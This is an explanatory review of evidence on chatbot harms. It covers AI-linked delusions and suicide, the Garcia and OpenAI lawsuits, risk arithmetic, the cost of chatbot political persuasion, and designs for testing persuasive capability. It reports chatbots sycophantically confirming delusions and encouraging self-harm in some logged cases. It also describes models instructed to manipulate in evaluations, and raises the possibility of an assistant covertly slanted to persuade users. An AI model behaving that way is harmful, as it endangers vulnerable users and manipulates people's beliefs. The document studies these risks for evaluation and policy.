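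Case reports show how difficult it is to separate a chatbot's influence from other causes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice, but the episode was substance-induced. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl with delusions and hallucinations who had exchanged thousands of messages over three months with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers. She also arrived at hospital with a fever after a week of total insomnia, and doctors investigated physical causes. In both cases the chatbot could have made an illness worse without having caused it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a provisional mechanism of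 this kind, in which a person's vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's sycophancy and errors.

Larger collections of cases are not much stronger evidence. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* brings together 35 studies and proposes a delusional feedback loop, but the studies include a 2005 experiment on computer companions and an evaluation of a wellbeing app that found benefits. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviews press reports and warns that they reflect what journalists and families believed. Newspapers are also unlikely to cover a conversation in which a chatbot calmed someone down.

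Patients had delusions about technology such as radio and television long before chatbots existed, and those devices may have shaped what people feared without making them ill. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* suggests that recommendation feeds lend themselves to beliefs about surveillance, while a chatbot's fluent replies encourage people to think that a mind is addressing them. If so, these technologies would change what delusions are about but not necessarily make them more common.

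Selection cannot explain the results of the randomised experiments, but those experiments measured confidence and preferences, mostly in the general population. Nobody could ethically try to induce a delusion. It is well established that agreement can make people more certain, and plausible that it worsens delusions in vulnerable people, but there is no good evidence yet that it causes psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Serious distortion appears to be rare in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Claude and, in 0.048% of them, found evidence that the user's view of reality had become distorted.

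### What a responsive listener can do

The features that make the loop possible also let a chatbot detect that someone sounds hopeless and direct them to help. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI describes training ChatGPT to respond to suicidal intent by acknowledging the person's feelings and referring them to a crisis line or professional help.

In the logs of people who had been harmed, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. A clinical service would not tolerate such a failure rate. Still, the chatbot often tried to directly protect someone in danger, which static text cannot do.

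Trials of chatbots designed for therapy report benefits. Moore and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder improved more with a generative chatbot than on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it receive no attention and know they are missing out, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot worked better than a good self-help book would have. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term reductions in symptoms of depression and anxiety. The meta-analysis found no significant long-term effect, but most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so this is little evidence either way on whether the benefits last.

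A chatbot's instructions may matter more than its model. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) randomly assigned 60 Afghan women to GPT-4 with instructions to be an empathetic, non-judgmental listener, to GPT-4 without those instructions, or to a waiting list. The results suggested that the supportive instructions, not the model alone, improved the women's mental health. The trial had only about 20 women in each group and needs repeating, but it shows that warmth is not always harmful, because a listener can acknowledge someone's pain without agreeing that their situation is hopeless.

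Evidence from everyday use is weaker. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for four weeks and reported promising preliminary results. Unusually, it also checked for inflated self-perception, the harm one might expect from constant agreement. But the study had no control group, and people often start using such an app when they feel particularly bad, so many would have felt better a month later without it. One of the study's authors also works for the company that makes Ash.

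*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports that AI support had an advantage only for people who had chosen it, although talking with an AI shifted people's preferences towards AI support whether or not they had chosen it. A study of people who chose to download an app may therefore overstate how much the app would help everyone else.

### Whether interactivity widens the range of outcomes

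If dialogue can make things both better and worse than a static text can, outcomes should vary more among chatbot users than among readers of the same article. There is strong evidence that chatbots' replies vary in this way. In the DelusionEval tests, every model saw the same histories, but the share of replies that discouraged self-harm or violence ranged from 5.0% (Qwen3.5-9B) to 63.2% (GPT-5.4). The political experiments found effects on users in both directions, since disagreeable chatbots made opinions less extreme and less certain. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI that argued against conspiracy theories also weakened false beliefs through dialogue.

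Static media can have helpful and harmful effects too, as research on suicide stories shows. But an editor can read an article before publishing it and remove a dangerous detail for every reader. A chatbot can help one person and endanger another, or help someone at first and endanger them later if its safeguards weaken. Nobody can review its replies in advance because they depend on what the user writes.

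It is less certain that this variety in replies leads to a wider range of outcomes, because many people ignore advice, whether good or bad. The trials of prolonged use mostly report averages, which can hide opposite effects on different people. Comparing the spread of outcomes between chatbot users and readers of a self-help text would help, but rare harms would still be hard to detect. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial the size of Kirk and colleagues' would include about two such people on average.

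## Comparing the size of the two risks: cases, reach and population effects

The total harm from any kind of influence depends on how many people it reaches and how much it changes their risk. Researchers can estimate that total for media coverage of suicide, but they can rarely identify the individuals affected. For chatbots, courts and journalists have detailed records of individual people, but hardly anyone has measured the effect on a population.

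### What statistics and transcripts show about cause

Statistics can be good evidence that coverage causes suicides and still be very little help in explaining a particular death. Suppose suicides rise by 13% after a celebrity's death, as in the pooled estimate. Of every 113 people who die by suicide in the following weeks, about 100 would have done so anyway, and the figures don't show which ones. The chance that the coverage made the difference for any one of the 113 is therefore about 12% (13 ÷ 113). Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so suicides would have to more than double before population figures alone could meet that standard.

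A chatbot transcript shows whether the chatbot mentioned a crisis line or agreed that nothing would improve, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who disclosed suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If she would otherwise have told one of them, the chatbot's availability may have done harm even if all its replies were kind, but if she would have told nobody, the chatbot may have been her only support. Her family had already seen her sleep, anxiety and mood get worse, so the chatbot was at most one influence among several.

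Transcripts from court cases also lack a comparison group. Lawyers and families study the conversations that came before a death, while people who received similar replies and recovered have little reason to publish theirs. Without transcripts from both groups, nobody can tell whether a type of reply makes death more likely.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known case concerns Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and therapists. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

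In the main ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including negligence, failure to warn and product liability, but dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling did not establish that the app contributed to the boy's death. Garcia's own complaint described other difficulties, including a diagnosis of anxiety and a mood disorder. His therapist, who did not know about the app, had blamed social media.

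The companies argued that Character.AI was not a product, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Courts generally treat a physical object as a product but not the ideas or words it carries. The judge therefore separated Garcia's complaints about content, such as what the characters wrote about sex and suicide, from her complaints about the app's design. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, that users could not report problems or exclude indecent material, and that the characters imitated human habits such as stuttering and pausing to type. The judge ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects like these, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas expressed in the app. She relied partly on an earlier Florida case in which a court had treated the Lyft app as a product because the plaintiff blamed it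 for distracting a driver and did not object to any idea in it.

Earlier suits over songs, games and broadcasts mostly failed because they blamed the ideas in those works. In McCollum v. CBS (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim by parents who said Ozzy Osbourne's songs had contributed to their son's suicide. It held that the First Amendment protected the songs and that the musician and his record company could not reasonably have foreseen the death. The Garcia ruling cites similar defeats. In one, a suit over the game Dungeons & Dragons, the court declined to extend product liability to words or pictures. Another suit blamed video games, a film and websites for a boy's decision to kill.

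Design and ideas are easier to separate in a song than in a chatbot. The lyrics are the same on every record player, so a faulty player is easy to tell apart from a harmful lyric. A chatbot's design helps determine what it writes. If its training makes it likely to agree that a user's life is hopeless, that agreement is both a design fault and an expressed idea. The judge avoided this difficulty by reasoning that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged defects. That reasoning could turn almost any complaint about content into one about design. Several of the alleged defects are also not specific to dialogue. For example, a video service can fail to check ages.

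The ruling also departed from McCollum on foreseeability. Garcia alleged that the companies had known about the dangers, partly because Google employees had raised concerns about people reading too much into a model's output. The judge reasoned that, if so, releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the companies could control. A record company has much less control because it cannot change a song after selling it.

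The judge accepted that Character Technologies could defend its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies had compared the output with video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why a language model's words should count as speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that interim wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

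Garcia's case was settled before a jury heard it. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia and all the defendants had reached an agreement (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court papers did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the agreement is not evidence about whether the chatbot caused harm, and the public will probably never see the evidence that a trial would have tested.

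### The lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces many more cases. In Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 sued the company, and Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) says his death brought the issue to wide attention. Their account of what ChatGPT did is an allegation, as are the accounts in the later cases. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's death in June 2026. In July, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder, which can itself cause delusions, alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

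In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a California court had coordinated a number of these cases into a single proceeding. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out many of the circumstances. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is correct and applies equally to its own account.

In one week of October 2026, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four new private suits, in addition to the dozen they had already filed, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A press release from Tech Justice Law (2026) covers three of the new suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The group expects the new cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

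On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. They coordinated their suits and share the same lawyers, but each filed in their own state. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Bernard and Hendrix list examples that range from encouraging suicide, violence and delusions to giving bad tax advice. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged, and they allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

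The states' main charge concerns what OpenAI said about safety, so they might win on it without proving that a conversation caused any particular death. A victory could change how companies describe and design chatbots without establishing how many people were harmed. The private plaintiffs must address causation more directly, and their suits could be more informative if they force OpenAI to disclose how often similar conversations occur and how it responded to them.

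### Excess deaths after media coverage

For media coverage, the total can be estimated with one multiplication:

excess deaths = people exposed × baseline rate × relative rise × duration

An imaginary country of 100 million people with 15 suicides per 100,000 people a year would have 15,000 suicides a year, or about 1,154 in a normal four-week period. If a famous person's suicide raises the rate by 13% for four weeks, about 150 more people die by suicide. The confidence interval for the pooled estimate, 8% to 18%, gives a range of 92 to 208 additional deaths. A more cautious rise of 10% gives 115.

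"People exposed" means the whole population, because the studies measured the rise across everyone, including people who never saw the coverage. If only a quarter of the country saw it and the entire effect fell on them, their risk would have risen by 52%, but there would still have been 150 additional deaths. Applying the 13% rise to that quarter alone would count only a quarter of those deaths.

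This effect is measurable because the deaths fall within four weeks. Chance alone would typically move a four-week total of 1,154 by about 34 deaths in either direction, so an increase of 150 stands out. The same 150 deaths spread over a year would be hard to distinguish from chance, which typically moves an annual total of 15,000 by about 122. Real totals vary even more because of seasons and trends. Researchers can look for a rise after the date of a celebrity's death. But people talk to chatbots every day, so a chatbot could cause as many deaths as a burst of coverage without producing a visible peak.

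### Suicidal conversations with ChatGPT

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This is the most recent published share. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the share represented about 1.2 million people. By February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, which would mean about 1.35 million people if the share had not changed.

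The share depends on an automated system that makes mistakes. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful proportion of the real cases. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are at risk and the system detects 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 700 of the other 999,000, it will flag 1,500 people, or 0.15%. Nearly half of those flagged would not be at risk, and the system would have missed 200 people who were. OpenAI does not give the system's error rates, and warns that later figures may not be comparable because its methods will change.

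A large number of suicidal conversations is not in itself evidence of harm. A crisis line receives many because people in danger call it. Suicidal thoughts are also common among people who have never used a chatbot. According to a figure cited by Platformer, a technology newsletter, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. OpenAI's lower figure of 0.15% does not show that ChatGPT's users are unusually safe, because it covers signs of planning or intent that users of all ages typed in one week, while the 12.6% covers thoughts over a whole year in one age group.

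To turn the weekly number into deaths, researchers would need a version of the same multiplication:

change in deaths = people who have such conversations × their baseline risk × relative change caused by the conversation

Each of the three quantities is uncertain. The total for the year could be anywhere from 1.35 million people, if the same people appeared in the figures every week, to about 70 million, if different people appeared every week. OpenAI's weekly share is not enough to narrow this range.

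Their baseline risk is also unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that 1.35 million people have these conversations in a year, and that 1 in 1,000 of them, or 1,350 people, would die by suicide without the chatbot. If the conversations raised their risk by 10%, 135 more people would die, and if the conversations lowered it by 10%, 135 fewer would. The chatbot could also lead to some deaths and prevent an equal number of others, which would leave the total unchanged.

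The relative change caused by the conversation is the most important missing quantity, because even its direction is unknown. In this example, an increase of about 11% would mean 150 additional deaths, as many as followed the celebrity's suicide in the imaginary country. Nobody has the evidence to say whether the real effect is larger or smaller than that.

Time spent with a chatbot is a poor substitute for this missing measurement. OpenAI says that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average and that fewer than 2% of them chat for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about typical use. But safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so the small group of heavy users, fewer than 20,000 in every million teenagers, may account for much of the risk. The figures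 also suggest that very few teenagers would see a reminder to take a break after three hours, which California requires for companion chatbots.

### The data that would fill the gap

Companies could provide part of the answer by studying the updates they already make. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If a company gave such an update to randomly chosen users first, and followed both groups with their consent, researchers could compare later hospital visits for self-harm. Nobody would have to receive a version the company believed was worse than the existing one. The comparison would measure the effect of better replies rather than the effect of having a chatbot, but that is more useful for deciding on safeguards.

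Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose 1 in 100 people who disclosed suicidal intent later went to hospital for self-harm, and the better version reduced this by 10%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need roughly 150,000 such people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect the same reduction in deaths, if 1 in 1,000 died, they would need about 1.5 million in each group. Only the largest companies have that many users in crisis, and few of those users may agree to share their medical records.

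Researchers could also compare people who died by suicide with similar people who did not, looking at how often each group used chatbots and what replies they received. Transcripts from lawsuits lack such a comparison group. The study would have to account for illness, which can increase both chatbot use and the risk of suicide. Coroners could help by recording chatbot use in a standard way, whether or not it appeared to contribute to the death.

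OpenAI's quality figures measure the model's replies, not what happened to the people who read them, so they cannot replace these data. The standard for a good reply is also uncertain, since clinicians who rated the model's replies on sensitive subjects agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### The price of persuading a voter

Political persuasion is easier to measure because researchers can randomly assign who is exposed to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates both the effect of each exposure and the cost of obtaining it.

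The first two experiments involved a total of 10,465 Americans. In the larger part of the immigration work, people either watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should pay the same lower college fees as state residents, or discussed the subject with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a five-point scale, the video raised support by 0.35 points and the chatbot by 0.36. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.20 and 0.21. In the second experiment, real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

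These results add to the evidence that a conversation does not always work better than a good static message, but newer or differently instructed chatbots might have done better. Chen and colleagues told their chatbot to listen, build rapport and show compassion, which was less effective than supplying facts in later experiments. In the second experiment, the chatbot typically wrote only 281 words per conversation.

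The cost of persuading one person is the cost of an exposure divided by the share of people it persuades. For the chatbot, Chen and colleagues assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as in the immigration experiment, and tried three ways of recruiting people. An advert on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. With about 5 cents of computing for each, that came to $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per person persuaded. Offering people $1 to take part reduced the cost per person persuaded to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a paid survey website, reduced it to $48.

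The estimate for video adverts was $100, but only under severe assumptions. People in an experiment have to pay attention, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the team used the lowest, 1%, partly because earlier field studies had found that campaigns persuade very few people. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect. They also used a price of $50 per 1,000 views, which campaign professionals gave them, although Google's data suggested $2.70 to $8.10.

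The table shows how much the comparison depends on these choices. The rows for 14% are recalculations from the published figures.

| Method | Cost per exposure | Lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advert, 1% of the effect survives | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Video advert, 14% survives | $0.05 | 0.7 points | $7 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert without payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
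| Chatbot, Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Chatbot, Prolific, 14% survives | $2.39 | 0.7 points | $341 |

Adverts become cheaper than every chatbot method if just over 2% of their effect remains outside the experiment. At Google's prices, they would be cheaper even at 1%, costing $5 to $16 per person. The chatbot's effect might shrink less than an advert's, because someone who chooses to chat is probably paying attention. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those on Prolific, so it would probably still shrink somewhat. Their estimate that chatbots are cheaper is therefore sensitive to how much each effect shrinks outside the experiment. They also call each persuaded person a vote, but they measured support for a policy, and many people who change their mind about college fees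 will still vote for the same party.

Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering $1 to talk to a chatbot, only 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) wrote two or more messages. Assuming the full effect of 5 percentage points, those conversations would have persuaded between three and four people. A video advert shown to all 8,253 would have persuaded about four people if only 1% of its effect survived, and about 58 at the experts' median estimate of the surviving share. If the response rate held, showing the chatbot advert to 130 million American adults would lead to an estimated 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people.

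### Whether reach matters more than the effect of each exposure

For campaigns that have to recruit their audience, reach matters more than how persuasive each exposure is. In the large British experiments, conversation was roughly one and a half times as persuasive as a short static message, an advantage far too small to make up for losing 99 of every 100 people. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about variation in exposure, and the results from Meta support it.

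The argument weakens when people are already talking to the chatbot. A company that wanted its assistant to favour a policy would not need to advertise for conversations, so the cost of persuading one person could fall to about $1, the computing cost of a conversation divided by the 5-point effect. If 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users discussed the policy with it once, 450,000 of those 9 million people might change their minds. This is an upper estimate, because an assistant that argued openly for a policy would attract attention, and one that slanted its answers subtly would probably persuade fewer people. Most of the effect might also fade within months, although a campaign could run in the weeks before an election.

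Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, but expected this to change as people used chatbots more. This conclusion still seems right for a campaign that must pay strangers to talk to a chatbot. It does not cover a popular assistant whose owner, or someone with access to its instructions, decides to use it for persuasion.

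With suicide, the size of the audience matters less than the number of people in it who are already at risk, which counts of users or page views don't show. A newspaper reaches these people along with everyone else, while a chatbot may reach them during a crisis they have chosen to tell it about. In the earlier example, people who disclosed suicidal intent had a baseline risk of 1 in 1,000, nearly seven times the rate in the imaginary country. A 10% increase in risk among those 1.35 million people would cause as many deaths as a 10% increase among 9 million people at the country's rate.

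Chatbots can also reach as many people as a broadcast, even though every conversation is different. When a company changes a model, everyone who uses it soon gets the new version, so a fault that makes replies slightly more dangerous could affect more than a million people in crisis within a week. A correction could reach them just as quickly, whereas a newspaper cannot change the copies it has sold.

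## How to test the persuasive capability of a system that responds

Persuasive capability is how far a system can shift beliefs or behaviour when someone directs it to do so. Developers want to measure it before releasing a model, which favours quick, cheap tests. But the cheapest tests leave out either the conversation or the human, and tests that include both need thousands of participants.

### Rating one written message

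Early tests measured the effect of a single text. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops Claude, had people rate their support for a controversial claim on a seven-point scale, read an argument for it written by a person or a model, and rate their support again. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) reports that OpenAI also tested how well its models could change opinions and classed GPT-4o's persuasive capability as a "medium" risk.

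One-message tests are easy to repeat because every model argues for the same claims. They also capture much of a conversation's effect, since a single message had between two-thirds and four-fifths of the effect of a dialogue in the experiments that compared them. But they cannot show how a model handles an objection, and they tend to use short texts, which hides any advantage a model gets from producing many claims quickly. Nobody has shown that being able to reply makes every model more persuasive by the same proportion. If it doesn't, one-message tests could rank models incorrectly, because a model that writes polished essays may be poor at working out what a particular person cares about.

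Anthropic also tried using a model instead of human readers to score the arguments. Cheng and You point out that the model's scores did not correlate well with people's judgements.

### Models that persuade other models

If a second model plays the person being persuaded, researchers can run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone. Cheng and You did this with 475 claims from debate websites and earlier studies. The persuader, DeepSeek-R1, raised the second model's support for a claim by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale after one round and by 1.27 after three. They concluded that persuasive power grows disproportionately when a model can adapt its strategy.

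The target of persuasion in this experiment was not a person but Llama-3.1-8B, a small model instructed to act as a fully rational agent that is not easily manipulated. The study's 45 human participants only read transcripts and judged whether the changes in the model's position were reasonable. They approved of the direction of the change in 77% of cases after the first round and 85% after the third, but their approval doesn't show that a real person would have responded the same way.

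The gain from extra rounds depended heavily on which model played the target. The last column of the table converts the difference to a 0–100 scale by treating the six steps between 1 and 7 as 100 points.

| Target model | Gain after one round | Gain after three rounds | Difference, 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 | 17.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 | 5.8 points |
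| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 | 5.5 points |

In experiments with people, conversation was about 3 points more persuasive than a good static text. Conversation was also more persuasive with all three simulated targets, but the gap in the headline result is almost six times the gap found in people. The comparison does not isolate the effect of replying, because three rounds contain more argument than one and the persuader's instructions differed between the two settings.

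The theory behind the experiment gives another reason for caution. Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics, studies a sender who chooses what information to reveal to a rational receiver. The receiver knows what the sender wants and allows for it, so the receiver's beliefs after all the possible messages must average out to the belief held beforehand:

E[μ] = μ₀

For example, if a receiver thinks a claim is 40% likely and half of the possible messages would raise that to 70%, the other half would have to lower it to 10%. A sender can still benefit by pushing beliefs just past the point where the receiver acts. But a seven-point rating follows belief fairly closely, so a large average rise in ratings suggests that the targets were not rational in this sense, unless they initially gave most of the claims too little support. Cheng and You accept that language models only approximate rational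 receivers.

### Whether simulated people predict real ones

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of simulated target with real people. The first was a plain language model, and the second was a language model with a map of related beliefs in its instructions. The third tracked its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. It split each of the persuader's messages into separate claims and used each claim to adjust the beliefs it related to. It then recalculated its belief in the statement under debate, and a language model wrote its reply.

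To see whether the targets could be fooled, the team used a persuader that only repeated, every turn, that the statement was true or false. The plain model moved 7.6 points more in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, and the model with the belief map moved 9.8 points more. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 shifted the plain model by less than a point, while repetition shifted it by 89. The Bayesian network moved 6.9 points less in response to repetition than to arguments.

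The choice of target also changed which persuader ranked highest. The team compared five leading models with the repeating persuader. Repetition ranked first against the target with the belief map, second against the plain model and last against the Bayesian network. A developer using either of the first two targets could conclude that a new model was less persuasive than a program that repeats one sentence.

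The Bayesian network behaves more sensibly, but there is little evidence that it predicts how people respond. Another language model rated its conversations about as human-like as real ones (81 and 80 out of 100), while the plain model's scored 65. But when Moore and colleagues compared the targets' final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs, the average error was almost the same for the network (0.143) as for each of the other targets (0.145). They call this a pilot result and leave it to future work to test whether persuaders that do well in simulation also do well with people.

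Simulated targets also seem to respond to different features of an argument than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked models to judge replies from an online forum where people say which ones changed their view. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They were also harder to persuade when they judged the exchange as observers than when they played the person in it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) gives a related reason to replace a rational bot with human targets: people may respond to rhetoric that the bot would ignore, or volunteer information that a persuader would otherwise have to ask for.

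Simulated participants are useful for cheaply finding faults in a model, such as threatening or lying when a target resists. Before using simulation to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers should rank a set of models by persuasiveness with both human and simulated participants and check that the two rankings agree.

### Live conversations with people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test by a developer. A Google DeepMind team ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some talked with the AI for at least five turns, while others turned over cards with short written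 arguments. Both the cards and the AI favoured one option.

The AI had a hidden goal in every conversation. One version was told to use manipulative techniques, and the other was told not to deceive. On policy and finance, both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did. In the health studies, people who talked to the version told not to deceive were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. The health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, which may have made them unusually convincing, and participants found the AI repetitive on health.

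Participants in India also responded differently from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test on British policy opinions, the most common type in this field, may therefore be little help in predicting how a model would affect someone's savings in Delhi.

This design compares a whole conversation with a short text, so it cannot show which feature of the conversation was responsible for any difference. Its main measures also don't show how far opinions moved. The team counted how many people crossed the midpoint of a 0–100 scale or moved further in the direction they already leaned, so a shift from 60 to 61 counted the same as a shift from 60 to 90.

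A live test can also record when a belief changes. Moore and colleagues asked participants for a rating after each of the AI's messages. They divided 84 people into 44 whose ratings barely moved (4 points on average) and 40 whose ratings moved a lot (44 points), mostly early on, before drifting part of the way back. Their method will divide any sample into groups, so the two types may be the lower and upper ends of a continuous range. Frequent questions may also make people stick to their previous rating. Researchers could address this by asking only a random half of participants for ratings during the conversation.

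### A design that separates the variables

A better experiment would vary one feature at a time. All participants would first rate a policy and write down their reasons, because explaining a view might itself change it. The researchers would then randomly assign them to an unrelated conversation, as a control, or to one of five versions of the same model arguing for the same position:

- A generic text of about 330 words with about 12 claims.
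- A tailored text of the same length, with the same number of claims, that answers the person's stated reasons.
- A long tailored text of about 1,900 words with about 37 claims.
- A constrained dialogue, in which the AI writes about 50 words at a time and waits about a minute and a half before each reply.
- A free dialogue with no limit on length or speed.

The lengths and numbers of claims come from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose constrained and unrestricted AIs produced roughly these amounts over six or seven turns.

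| Comparison | What the difference identifies |
|---|---|
| Tailored text and generic text | The effect of answering stated reasons |
| Long tailored text and tailored text | The effect of more claims, without any replies |
| Constrained dialogue and tailored text | The effect of replying when the AI can say little |
| Free dialogue and long tailored text | The effect of replying when the AI can say a lot |
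| Free dialogue and constrained dialogue | The combined effect of more claims and faster replies |

Comparing the last four versions also shows whether information and interaction strengthen each other. Suppose the tailored text raises support by 6 points, the long text by 9, the constrained dialogue by 7 and the free dialogue by 12. The free dialogue then leads the tailored text by 6 points. Extra claims alone would account for 3 of those points and replies alone for 1. The remaining 2 would appear only when the AI can both make extra claims and reply, perhaps because it can use an objection to choose among its many facts.

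These comparisons work only if the versions match on everything else. People read 330 words in under two minutes, but six slow replies take more than nine minutes. Researchers could release each text a paragraph at a time, on the schedule of a real conversation, so that everyone spends the same amount of time on the subject. Some people may quit because of the wait, and more may quit one version than another, so the main analysis should include everyone assigned to each version.

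Matching the number of claims is harder because some people end a conversation after two turns and others after ten. One solution is to base each long text on a finished conversation with another participant who gave similar reasons. The reader would see the same claims, including answers to that participant's objections, but could not raise their own. If free dialogue still persuaded more, the difference would show the effect of replying to the particular person.

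### How many participants it would take

The number of people needed in each group depends on how much ratings vary and how small a difference the researchers want to detect:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the experiment the usual 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. SD is the residual standard deviation, the spread that remains in people's final ratings after accounting for their first ratings. With a residual standard deviation of 20 and a difference of 3 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 400 ÷ 9, or about 700 people per group.

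Halving the difference to 1.5 points quadruples the number of people needed per group, from about 700 to about 2,800, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The five versions and the control group would need about 4,200 people in total to detect a 3-point difference and 16,700 to detect a 1.5-point one. Detecting an average gain as small as the 0.43 points that personalisation produced in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* would take about 34,000 people per group.

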